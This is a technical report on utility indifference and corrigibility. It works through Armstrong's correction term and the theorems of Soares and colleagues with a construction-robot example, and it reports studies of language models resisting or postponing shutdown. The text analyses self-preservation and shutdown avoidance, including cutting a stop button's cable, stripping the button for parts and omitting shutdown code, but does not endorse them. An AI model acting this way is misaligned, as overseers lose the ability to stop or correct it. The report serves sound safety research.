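# Side Effects of Making Agents Indifferent to Interventions on Their Own Cognition

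## Why make an agent indifferent to being changed?

Utility indifference is a way of designing an artificial agent so that it expects the same utility whether or not a particular intervention happens, and therefore has nothing to gain by preventing it. This report uses "intervention on cognition" to mean a change that people make from outside to how an agent thinks or acts, such as shutting it down, giving it a new goal, overriding its actions or editing its beliefs. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set out the idea of utility indifference in 2010, and later researchers have extended it and found serious faults in it.

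### Expected utility and the incentive to resist

Suppose a robot runs a building site, and its job is to put up a ten-storey office block. It schedules deliveries and writes the software that drives the cranes and diggers. A site manager watches the work and has a stop button. This example expands on a construction project that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that gave the shutdown problem its usual form.

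Suppose the robot is an expected-utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, the robot multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest sum. Saying that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something means only that the sum is higher. Real systems are messier, but theorists still use the model, partly because of a theorem that Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009): an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for travel and never end up better off.

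Suppose a finished block is worth 100 to the robot, an unfinished one is worth nothing, and the robot estimates a one in five chance that the manager will stop the job for good. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 = 80. Cutting the button's cable uses an hour of crane time, worth 1, but makes completion certain, which gives 100 − 1 = 99. The robot therefore cuts the cable, and would do so as long as cutting it lost less than 20 in utility. The robot has this incentive even though the calculation places no value on its survival, because an abandoned site is worth zero to it.

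Even a harmless goal can lead an agent to resist being shut down. The standard illustration, from Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so stopping people from unplugging it becomes a subgoal, and nothing in a utility function about chess counts against hurting someone who tries.

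Much the same reasoning applies to a change of goal. Suppose the client goes bankrupt and the town would rather have a small clinic on the site. With a new utility function, the robot would build a good clinic, but it decides whether to permit the change using its current function, which assigns no value to clinics. Learning that its programmers had meant clinics all along would not help, as Soares and colleagues point out, because the robot would still judge outcomes by the old function. It would instead have a reason to hide the mismatch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) treats shutdown and goal change as interchangeable, because shutdown is a switch to the goal of shutting down at once, and a new goal amounts to shutting the agent down and replacing it with a different one.

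An agent may sometimes accept changes to its goals. Omohundro mentions a system so poor that it accepts payment for adopting some of a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system that would rather have its goals altered than be destroyed. In both cases the system still judges the change by its current goals, and the alternative is worse by those goals.

### How much weight the argument bears

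The incentive belongs to an idealised agent, and several philosophers think people have read too much into it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. If the building robot also gives weight to what the manager wants, cutting the cable has a drawback that the sum above left out. J. Dmitri Gallow found that desires picked at random bias an agent toward some choices, including preserving its desires, but don't guarantee any of them (summarised in *The Veto Variable*, 2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having the incentive from acting on it, since a system that would score higher by continuing still needs a policy that acts on this and some means of affecting the off switch. Sometimes continuing wouldn't score higher, for instance when the office block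 is finished.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, makes a more radical objection, denying that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all. An agent that drops a goal is worse at achieving it, but by then it no longer has the goal, so at no moment does it fail to take the means to an end it holds. In *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant concedes that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational; the claim is only that abandoning it breaks no rule. This seems right about instrumental rationality in a thin sense, but it gives little reason to expect the building robot to accept being changed. A maximiser scores the option of letting people change it badly because it evaluates that option before the change, with the utility function it has then.

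As of September and October 2026, AI models mostly stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into the records of half-finished software tasks 63,000 times, and gave seven models a tool for checking that a request really came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest overall rate for a single model in any of these settings was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In the developer sessions, the same model failed to comply with 18.2% of direct requests to stop. About 61% of all failures in those sessions came after a model had checked the request and found it genuine. One model, Kimi K3, postponed a verified shutdown, giving the reason that "the task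 fix is complete and unsubmitted". This resembles the building robot's reasoning, but Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish a motive.

Instructions also greatly affect whether models resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When models were plainly instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, telling the models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

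So the case for worrying rests mainly on theory, with some suggestive evidence. Indifference methods address the agent the theory describes, which actually maximises and does it well.

### What people might want to change

Hudson gives three reasons why a developer might need to change an agent's goal. The developer may have specified it wrongly, the agent may have generalised badly from its training, or the developer's preferences may have changed, as in the clinic example. Any of these can happen without the agent going spectacularly wrong, and fixing them needn't mean shutting it down.

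- *Shutdown.* The manager presses the button and the robot stops for good, or until someone restarts it.
- *Goal replacement.* The manager swaps the office block for the clinic. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied the version in which an agent is supposed to learn its later values from people, and found that its current values give it a motive to manipulate what it learns.
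- *Action override.* The robot keeps its goal, but for a while an operator's commands replace its own. *Safely interruptible agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, deals with a learning agent that an operator sometimes steers out of a harmful sequence of actions. If the agent expects reward from that sequence, it may learn over time to disable the button.
- *Belief editing.* An engineer alters the probabilities the robot works with, for instance by setting the chance of a shutdown to zero.

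A commenter on Armstrong's original blog post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, suggested editing the agent's beliefs instead of its utility function, by assigning probability zero to every world in which the feared event happens and rescaling the other probabilities. Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same, but replied that the agent might work out that someone had tampered with its beliefs, and why. Since it would still prefer one outcome to the other, it might resist the edit by trying to restore its original beliefs.

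### Why not simply forbid resistance?

Blocking one form of resistance can lead an agent to use another, as a small game from Hudson shows. The agent can pursue its goal openly or first give up a little utility to unplug the off switch, and it can also choose whether to ignore stop requests. When it can ignore them without losing utility, it leaves the switch plugged in and does so. If the designers then make ignoring them impossible, unplugging the switch becomes the best move for an agent that expects a stop request.

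Penalties for deception or sabotage have the same problem, according to Soares and colleagues. The penalised agent can still gain by misleading its programmers, so it has reason to search for ways of doing so that the definition of "deception" misses. They think building a system that runs such a search is a mistake, even if the search fails. Similarly, they say, if a toaster burns the bread, nobody should fix it by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

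Indifference is meant to remove what an agent gains by resisting intervention. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) opens with a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. This achieves little by itself, because a very intelligent AI that meant to defect would only need to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. But if the AI valued its own destruction as much as a successful defection, seizing the detonator would gain it nothing and would add a step that could fail. The AI would most likely defect without seizing the detonator, and the person could blow it up.

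Indifference methods are meant for utility functions too complicated for people to follow. They leave the function as it is and add a correction term when the intervention happens, so that the agent neither gains nor loses by it. The more obvious approach, setting the two utilities equal by hand, requires knowing the utility of defection. Armstrong notes that anyone who knew that would set it to zero or minus infinity and would not need explosives. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) still lists being usable with such complicated functions as a main attraction, along with the hope that the indifference would hold for an agent far more capable than its controllers.

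The commenter under the 2010 post pointed out that, in the detonator story, the person in the room may have other ways to stop the AI, such as a telephone. Indifference applies only to the event the designers pick, so an AI indifferent to the explosives alone would still have reason to look cooperative until it could defeat the other means of stopping it. Armstrong granted that the explosives might make little difference and that the example "wasn't ideal".

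### Five requirements and a wider ideal

Soares and colleagues turned the problem into a specification. The programmers have a *normal utility*, written U_N, which is their first and possibly mistaken attempt at stating what they want. They also have a *shutdown utility*, U_S, which favours shutting down safely. They need to combine these into one utility function U that meets at least five requirements:

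1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to cause anyone else to.
4. U gives it reason to build subagents and successors (other programs or agents, including modified versions of itself) only so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

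The third requirement is there because a designer can overcompensate. If a halted site scored higher than a finished block, the building robot would have reason to get itself halted, for example by swinging a crane over the manager's hut. The fourth covers the crane software, because a robot hasn't really shut down if its cranes carry on.

The paper offers no function that meets all five requirements. It also assumes that someone can write down U_S, an assumption it describes as unrealistic. That person would have to decide whether the robot should let go of the controls the instant the button is pressed, even with a load in the air and people nearby. They would also have to decide whether it should take down everything it has started, which would keep parts of it running for days.

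The five requirements are a small version of a broader property, named *corrigibility* in the same paper. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers. It preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

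None of the five requirements covers repair or reporting. Suppose the cable of the stop button on the building site has frayed and will fail within a week. A robot that walks past it every morning still meets the specification as written, because it isn't preventing anyone from pressing the button, isn't causing anyone to press it, and hasn't built anything that disobeys.

### Resisting, not caring, and wanting it to work

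Agents with three different attitudes to an intervention would treat the frayed cable differently. An ordinary maximiser resists the intervention. It benefits if the stop button doesn't work, so it leaves the cable alone or damages it further. An indifferent robot will neither cut the cable nor give up ten minutes of crane time to mend it, because it would gain nothing from either. A robot that wanted correction to work, perhaps because it took the manager's decision to halt as evidence about which outcomes were good, would mend the cable or report it.

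Armstrong himself drew this contrast, for agents that learn their goals from people, in a note titled *Learning values versus indifference*. An indifferent agent has no incentive to manipulate or preserve the learning process. An agent that is simply uncertain about its goal typically has both incentives. It benefits from learning its goal, so it protects the channel through which it learns. But if a human's answer determines the goal, and one answer makes it easier to score well, the agent also has reason to try to elicit that answer.

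An agent may resist an intervention for some of the same reasons that it does things its designers want. The building robot cuts the cable because it expects to do valuable work if it keeps running. The same expectation leads it to maintain its motors, to learn which days the manager tends to halt the job so that nobody leaves concrete half poured, and to tell the manager when an alarm is false. Designers also may not want an agent to rewrite its own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, contains a proof that they can build an agent that will not do so, even though it can modify itself in any way at any time. Indifference cancels a difference in expected utility between two futures, and it is an open question how much of this useful behavior depends on that difference.

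## How is indifference built, and what does it make the agent ignore?

The simplest way to combine the two goals is to score outcomes by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. Suppose for now that U_S is a crude function that gives a fixed score, c, to any final action that counts as shutting down, and less to anything else. A building robot with this combined function stops after a press, because stopping then scores higher than carrying on. The problem arises before the press, while the robot can still influence whether anyone presses the button.

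### Why a fixed payoff fails

The size of c matters when U_S and U_N are added together, because the robot can then compare a press with no press. If U_S were the robot's whole utility function, the size of c wouldn't matter, because adding the same constant to every outcome doesn't change their ranking. An agent whose only goal was to shut down would behave the same for a payoff of 1 or 1,000.

In a smaller-scale version of the building-site example, the finished block is worth 10 and cutting the button's cable wastes crane time worth 0.1. The chance that the manager stops the job is still one in five, and c is the robot's payoff if that happens. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × c, or 8 + 0.2c. Cutting the cable prevents a press, so it is worth 10 − 0.1, or 9.9. The robot therefore cuts the cable whenever c is below 9.5.

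Soares and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 1, which says that the agent prefers any action that does slightly worse than the default by U_N but makes a press less likely, if c is low enough. Theorem 2 says that the agent also prefers such an action when it makes a press more likely, if c is high enough. Suppose that swinging a crane over the manager's hut also lowers U_N by 0.1 and raises the chance of a press to 70%. This is worth 0.3 × 9.9 + 0.7c, which is more than leaving the button alone is worth when c is above 10.06.

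In stating the shutdown problem, Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent never bring about its own shutdown, arguing that an agent might reasonably encourage people to stop it when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This argument doesn't apply to the robot in Theorem 2, which creates the danger to collect the payoff. Soares and colleagues grant that their description also covers some innocent behaviour. For example, a robot that spends extra time making its crane software obey stop commands scores lower on U_N, and the manager may be less inclined to press the button as a result.

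With a payoff between 9.5 and 10.06, the robot would lose more than it gained by using either trick. But if using a trick meant losing only 0.01, the safe range would shrink to between 9.95 and 10.006, and a very capable agent will presumably find tricks with such small losses. The only payoff that stays safe as the loss falls to zero is 10, which is what the robot could get by finishing the job.

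Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the same problem in a car factory that runs for 25 time steps. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production. After that, it does best by making electric cars. The button press comes after step 6 if the agent doesn't interfere, but the agent can give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby, which moves the button press 0.6 of a step earlier or later. The agent lobbied for delay when an electric car earned 0.5, 1 or 1.5 after the button press, didn't lobby when it earned 2, and lobbied for an earlier button press when it earned 2.5 or more.

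Holtman's agent has perfect foresight and computes the best plan, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic and isn't evidence about how real systems behave. In practice, somebody has to know the figure of 2 before the factory opens, because if people settle it at the moment of the press, the agent can lobby over the figure instead. The right figure can also change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it more to lose from a shutdown. Likewise, if the client offers a bonus that makes the finished block worth 13, a shutdown payoff of 10 becomes too low.

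### The correction term

Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution, which is to have the agent compute the balancing figure itself. Armstrong relied on the fact that adding the same constant to the value of every outcome doesn't change an agent's behaviour. The designers can therefore raise or lower the value of the whole shutdown branch until it equals that of the other branch, without changing what the agent does once it is in the shutdown branch.

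Soares and colleagues work this out in a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action, a. It then observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a second action. U_S no longer has to be crude, and may take account of everything the agent has done. The combined utility function is:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

The correction term f(a) makes the two cases equal in expectation, whatever the first action was:

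f(a) = E[U_N given no press; a] − E[U_S given a press; a]

Here E[… ; a] is the expected value if the agent takes action a. The first part of f adds the value the agent would have achieved without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts the value the agent expects from shutting down, so the agent has no reason to cause a press. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, then f is 8, and the shutdown branch is worth 2 + 8 = 10. If the client's bonus raises normal operation to 13, f rises to 11 and both branches are worth 13. An agent that acts many times needs a correction like this for every partial history it might reach.

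The agent can compute f, even though the definition looks circular. f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. But when the agent picks its second action, the first action a is already fixed, so f(a) is a constant that adds the same amount to every remaining option. The agent will therefore pick whichever option ranks highest under U_S, and it can work that out without knowing f. This also proves Theorem 3, which says that after a press the agent acts exactly like a U_S-maximiser.

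Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that all such methods have to use the agent's own expectations, and this applies to the expectations in f. Suppose the engineers think the finished block is worth 9 while the robot expects 10. If they fix f at 7, the robot values the shutdown branch at 9 and the finished block at 10, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown.

### Why the agent acts as if no press will come

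Theorem 4 of Soares and colleagues says what an agent with this utility function maximises before it knows whether there will be a press. The proof is short. Write p for the probability of a press if the agent takes action a, N for E[U_N given no press; a], and S for E[U_S given a press; a], so that f(a) = N − S. Then:

E[U; a] = (1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = (1 − p) × N + p × N = N

Both p and S have cancelled. The agent ranks its first actions by N alone, which is how well each one does by U_N if no press comes. The building robot's options now look like this:

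| First action | Chance of a press | U_N if no press | U_S if a press | f | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build as normal | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Hide the button | 5% | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Swing a crane over the hut | 70% | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

Hiding the button and provoking the manager each score 0.1 less than the best option because they use crane time. However little crane time they used, the robot would not do either just to change the chance of a press.

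It follows immediately that, before the press, the agent chooses exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that no press was coming (Theorem 5). The site manager gets a robot that works at full effort, leaves the button alone and stops when told to. But the agent can exploit the condition "given no press" by arranging for a press to follow bad news.

### A press that fails, or no press at all

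Armstrong's 2010 report uses a slightly different comparison. The designers choose a random event with two outcomes and group possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. They leave utilities unchanged for one outcome. For the other, they subtract the group's average utility for that outcome and add its average for the first. These are the same two terms as in f. Armstrong proved that the agent's decisions before the event don't depend on how likely either outcome is.

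Armstrong's 2015 paper applies this to an off switch. The button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. The correction makes the agent value a signal that gets through as much as one that is blocked. Armstrong wanted the random event to be something like a quantum measurement, because the agent can't learn or do anything that shifts its probability and will never conclude that a blocked signal is impossible. If it did, it would have to average over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero.

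The agent in this version compares a press that works with a press that fails, whereas the agent of Soares and colleagues compares a press with no press. *Indifference utility functions* gives the compensation as the old goal's expected utility after a press that fails, minus the new goal's expected utility after a press that works. The choice of comparison can matter a good deal, because people who have tried to stop the agent and failed behave differently from people who have decided to let it carry on. *All the indifference designs* treats this difference as a real problem for the approach. A manager who has pressed the button and sees the cranes still moving will go and find the main fuse. The robot would then expect a failed press to be worth less than no press, perhaps 4 instead of 10. The compensation would raise the value of a successful press only to 4, so the robot would still have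 a reason to stop the manager from pressing the button.

### Three aims and a robot with wristbands

In the paper that brought these methods together, first posted in 2017 and revised in 2018, Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish three things a designer might want from indifference:

- *Event-dependent rewards.* The agent's reward depends on some event, but the agent has no motive to change the event's probability.
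- *Effective disbelief.* The agent acts as if some event could never happen.
- *Seamless transition.* The agent pursues one goal wholeheartedly, long-term plans included, and then switches to another without having taken the switch into account beforehand.

They illustrate all three with a robot at a concert venue. Half the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and each person looks the correct age group with probability two thirds. At the entrance, the robot can give someone an "18 and over" wristband, refuse them one, or ask for ID, which loses it 1. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human checks the person's ID, corrects any mistake and fines the robot 1. Later the robot serves at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each it gives to someone without.

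Each reward works well alone. With only the entrance reward, the robot gives wristbands to the people who look old enough, and with only the bar reward, it serves the people who have wristbands. With both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband. Judging people by their looks earns it an average of 149/300 (about 0.5) per customer, because half the customers get wristbands and it is rarely fined. Giving everyone a wristband earns 99/100, because nearly everyone can then buy a drink and the robot is fined for only one customer in 200.

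The bar reward is a problem because it depends on something the robot controls. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if its probability, from any point onwards, is the same under every policy the agent could follow, and *riggable* otherwise. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history. A customer's age is unriggable, but a wristband is riggable. Whether the stop button on the building site gets pressed is also riggable, since the manager decides after watching the robot work.

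One way to achieve the first aim is to replace the riggable event with a similar one that can't be rigged. The bar reward could depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for ID. That depends only on the customer's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that people can then no longer use the actual event to control the agent. Their alternative is to reward the robot only in cases where a human has checked ID. In those cases the wristband matches the customer's age whatever the robot did, but at the bar the robot still acts on the wristband it sees.

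### Disbelief as a constant reward

The second aim doesn't require tampering with the agent's beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13 shows that if an event Z is unriggable, an agent that thinks Z is impossible behaves the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs whose reward is some constant c whenever Z happens.

To see why, let q be the probability of Z, and let D(π) be the reward that policy π would earn on average in the worlds where Z doesn't happen. The agent that thinks Z is impossible considers only those worlds, so it maximises D(π). The agent with accurate beliefs expects:

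q × c + (1 − q) × D(π)

Neither q nor c depends on the policy. The second agent's total is therefore D(π) multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, and the two agents rank every policy the same way. (This assumes that Z isn't certain.)

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate indifference with a bet that wins 1 if a coin lands tails and loses 1,000 if it lands heads. An agent convinced that the coin always lands tails accepts the bet. So does an agent that knows the coin is fair but whose reward is zero whenever it lands heads, because the loss of 1,000 doesn't affect its reward.

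The proof fails if the agent can change q, which is why the fixed shutdown payoff didn't work. Because the payoff c was constant, the robot could gain by making shutdown more or less likely. The correction term makes the payoff vary with the action. If the shutdown branch is always worth as much as the other branch, the probability drops out again, even though the agent can alter it.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists indifference and ignorance as two ways to counter an agent's drive to preserve itself, and notes that they are equivalent "in a certain sense". They lead to the same choices but different beliefs. An indifferent building robot still puts the chance of a button press at one in five, although it acts as if the chance were zero. Making an agent ignorant means planting a false belief, which it might discover and try to undo. Another problem, which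 Armstrong raised, is that "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define for a machine. A random event on a wire is much easier to specify.

Designers also choose which event the agent treats as impossible. If they adjust the value of worlds where the shutdown signal gets through to match that of worlds where it doesn't, the agent acts as if its off switch never works. The reverse adjustment makes it act as if the switch always works. Armstrong suggested using this on an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions but might word its answers to manipulate readers. If a random process has a tiny chance of erasing each answer before anyone reads it, designers can set the value of worlds where someone reads the answer to that of worlds where nobody does. The oracle then has nothing to gain from manipulating readers.

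At the concert venue, the robot is made to disbelieve the event "no human checks this customer". It gets zero whenever that happens, which is 99% of the time, so only the checked customers affect its choices. When a customer is checked, a wristband given to a teenager is always removed and the robot is fined, so it goes back to judging people by their looks. It still doesn't ask for ID, because asking would certainly lose it 1, while a guess has only a one in three chance of bringing a fine of the same size.

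### Corrective rewards

For a seamless transition, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *corrective reward*, a single payment at the moment of the switch. Let R be the old reward, R′ the new one and t the last step before the switch. Just after t, the agent receives:

C = (the most it could expect from R if it went on pursuing R) − (what it now expects from R′)

Their Theorem 17 states that an agent maximising R′ + C acts optimally for R up to time t and optimally for R′ afterwards. After the switch, the agent's actions can't change C, so it pursues only R′. Before the switch, the expected R′ cancels against the second part of C, leaving the best achievable total for R, which the agent maximises. This is the same cancellation as in Theorem 4, for an agent that takes many steps.

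Suppose the wristband robot switches from the entrance reward to the bar reward once the customer is inside. C subtracts the customer's value at the bar, which is 1 with a wristband and 0 without, so the robot's total is always its entrance reward alone. The robot judges people by their looks because it loses 1/300 per customer in fines that way, compared with 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband. Later it serves whoever has a wristband, as before.

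Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that R′ + C isn't stable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting C from its own code. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of R′, which gives the agent a small reason to keep C and probably doesn't change its behaviour.

Corrective rewards also work when people override an agent's actions without changing its goal. Sarsa is a learning algorithm that estimates how good an action is partly from the value of the next action. If an operator imposes a next action with a low value, the estimate falls, and the agent may learn to avoid places where operators step in. The correction adds back the difference in value between the action the agent would have chosen and the imposed one, multiplied by the learning rate and the discount factor for future rewards. With values of 5 and 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount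 factor of 0.9, the correction is 0.36. Q-learning needs no correction because it always assumes that the best available action comes next. In effect, it disregards the possibility that anyone will change its policy, so Everitt and colleagues count it as a case of ignorance.

### What drops out

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) presents utility indifference as an algorithm with one decision before a possible shutdown instruction and one after it. At the first decision, the agent in effect assumes that no instruction can come. At the second, it weighs U_N against U_S by how likely it thinks it is that the instruction was given. The proof that such an agent shuts down properly requires several assumptions, including that the agent can still obey after whatever it did first, which the correction term does not ensure.

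Armstrong proved a similar result about timing. Suppose the building robot can fit a cheap roof today, worth 3 by its current goal, or wait until Friday for better materials and fit one worth 5. It is certain that the manager will switch it to building a clinic on Thursday. The robot still waits, so the office block never gets a roof. Armstrong intends this result, because the agent is not supposed to prepare for the switch. He concedes that the design also has a drawback, since the agent will give up anything it may value after the switch for a tiny gain by its present goal.

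The cancellation in Theorem 4 explains both cases. The agent's expected utility equals E[U_N given no press; a], and U_S doesn't appear in that expression, so anything that matters only if the intervention happens has no effect on what the agent does beforehand. If two actions do equally well when the work continues, the robot has no preference between them, even if one would let it stop safely and the other would leave a load of steel hanging over the street. If the second action is even slightly better for the office block, the robot takes it.

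## Why would an indifferent agent let its off switch decay?

When the building robot writes the software for its cranes and diggers, it has to decide whether the machines will obey the stop button. It could write software that safely stops them after a press, but that takes a little time and computing power. An indifferent robot won't use any for this, however dangerous the machines would be without a stop function. Soares and colleagues use a similar case to show that an indifferent agent doesn't maintain its own ability to shut down.

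### The crane software

Let v_N be the robot's expected score by U_N if nobody presses the button, and v_S its expected score by U_S if somebody does. Suppose leaving out the stop function gives v_N = 10 and v_S = −1,000, because U_S heavily penalises continuing to move after a press. Including it gives v_N = 9.9 and v_S = 0. The correction term f is v_N minus v_S, as before.

| Crane software | v_N | v_S | f | Value of a press (v_S + f) | Expected U |
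|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop function | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop function | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The robot leaves the stop function out and gains 0.1. In general, if one action has a higher v_N and another has a higher v_S, the agent takes the first, no matter how small the gain in v_N or how large the loss in v_S (Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues).

Making the penalty bigger would not help. If runaway cranes scored −1,000,000, the correction would rise to 1,000,010 and the robot's expected score would still be 10. The chance of a press makes no difference either, so the robot would leave the function out even if it were 99% sure that the manager was about to stop the job.

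A robot with no correction term would have included the stop function. With a one in five chance of a press, its expected value would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192 without the function and 0.8 × 9.9 = 7.92 with it. It would leave the function out only if it put the chance of a press below about one in 10,000. That robot would also have an incentive to cut the button's cable, since a press lowers the value it gets from 9.9 to 0. Both incentives depend on how the robot values a press, and the correction term removes both.

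The indifferent robot is still willing to shut down. Once the button is pressed, it maximises U_S and would do almost anything to stop the cranes. But it had no reason to prepare before the press, when preparing would have been easy. It also has no reason to mend the frayed cable in the first section, or to check that the shutdown instruction it receives is the correct one.

A stop function might still increase U_N, since crane accidents delay office blocks. If preventing accidents this way increased U_N by more than 0.1, the robot would write one. But the robot would design it for jams and collisions, and it might not respond to the manager's button. People want the button mainly for cases where U_N is wrong, so relying on U_N to keep the button working is risky.

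### The minus sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who wrote the corrigibility paper with Soares and Armstrong, traced the flaw in Armstrong's original proposal to a minus sign. The correction subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down. If the agent does something that lowers this utility by 1,000, the correction grows by 1,000 and fully offsets the loss. Their argument includes the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

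The designers could calculate the correction once and fix it at 9.9, the right figure for a robot whose cranes can stop. A press with unstoppable cranes would then be worth −1,000 + 9.9 = −990.1, so the robot would write the stop function. But the fixed correction would become too low, as before, once the client's bonus raised the value of the finished block to 13.

So the correction has to change with circumstances, and Yudkowsky and Fallenstein argue that both ways of arranging this are bad. The first is for the robot to calculate a new figure each day. Today's robot, using a figure of 9.9, would want its later self to fight a shutdown that threatens a block worth 13, but the later self, using a new figure of 13, would not fight it. Today's robot therefore has a reason to rewrite its later self. The second way, which Soares and colleagues use, is to build all the future recalculations into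 the utility function from the start. The robot is then consistent over time, but it also expects compensation for any damage to its ability to shut down.

This applies to the robot's own code as well as the cranes. If deleting its shutdown routine frees a little memory for scheduling deliveries, the robot deletes it. Soares and colleagues say the agent wouldn't accept "even the slightest inconvenience" to preserve its shutdown behaviour as it acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its source code.

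### Going round the button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small change can affect whether an indifferent system stays within reach of its off switch. In CIRL, an AI system is unsure what a person wants and learns it from what the person does. In Carey's game, the system can take a safe route, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky route's value and gives the system orders.

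One time in ten, the system has a sign error in its reward function and scores the −50 outcome as 54. A faulty system takes the risky route whatever the person orders, so one game in 20 ends with a loss of 50. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can make up in the other games.

A stop button on the risky route solves the problem if engineers hard-code the system to obey it. The person orders the safe route and presses the button if the system takes the risky one anyway. The person gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

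Carey then adds a detour that avoids the button. The system is indifferent, meaning that shutting down gives it the same reward it expected to receive from the button onward. If the detour slightly lowers its reward, the system takes the ordinary route and the person can stop it. If the detour slightly raises its reward, a faulty system takes it, and the person loses 50 whenever the risky outcome is bad.

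Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small cost, because the system might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. On the building site, the button's cable might contain copper worth 0.01 to the office block. An indifferent robot would strip it out, leaving the manager no better off than if the robot had cut the cable to avoid being stopped. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong concedes that the AI may dismantle the button's setup for raw materials, and concludes that designers must combine indifference with "more active measures".

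Carey calls this version of indifference "very naive" because it compensates the system only for what the system expects once it has reached the button. But the correction term from Soares and colleagues doesn't help, because their agent ranks actions by v_N and the detour scores slightly higher on v_N. Carey also suggests that the detour could stand for the system removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. The game would then show the same failure with successors that the crane software shows.

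Whether the robot keeps the off switch therefore depends on which option takes less work. If its standard crane-control package already contains a stop function that would take an hour to remove, the robot leaves it in, but if it writes the software from scratch, it omits the function because adding it is extra work. Designers could exploit this by making the stoppable version easier to build, which seems worth doing. But the robot faces the choice again at each upgrade, and a capable robot that redesigns its machines often enough will probably find a version that works slightly better without the function.

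Removing all the small losses and gains leaves the agent's choice undefined. Carey considers having the agent defer to a human whenever it is indifferent. But an agent that is always indifferent to shutdown would have to defer whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown. For a robot whose manager is watching it work, that covers nearly everything it does, so giving it autonomy would have little point. Hudson's later method lets the agent reject changes without penalty and, as *Defining corrigible and useful goals* explains, breaks the tie with a small bonus for accepting them.

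### Nothing protects the correction term

In a 2010 report, Armstrong hoped that a self-improving AI would keep its indifference. He treated the correction as a filter on the utility function, and wrote that it "feels evident" that an AI with a filtered function would replace it only with another filtered one. An AI might make an exception if it had some special reason to drop the filter, for instance if another agent had sworn to blow up every AI that had one. Armstrong also warned that the assumption might fail in other ways. For example, the AI might raise the value of defecting in situations that the filter didn't cover.

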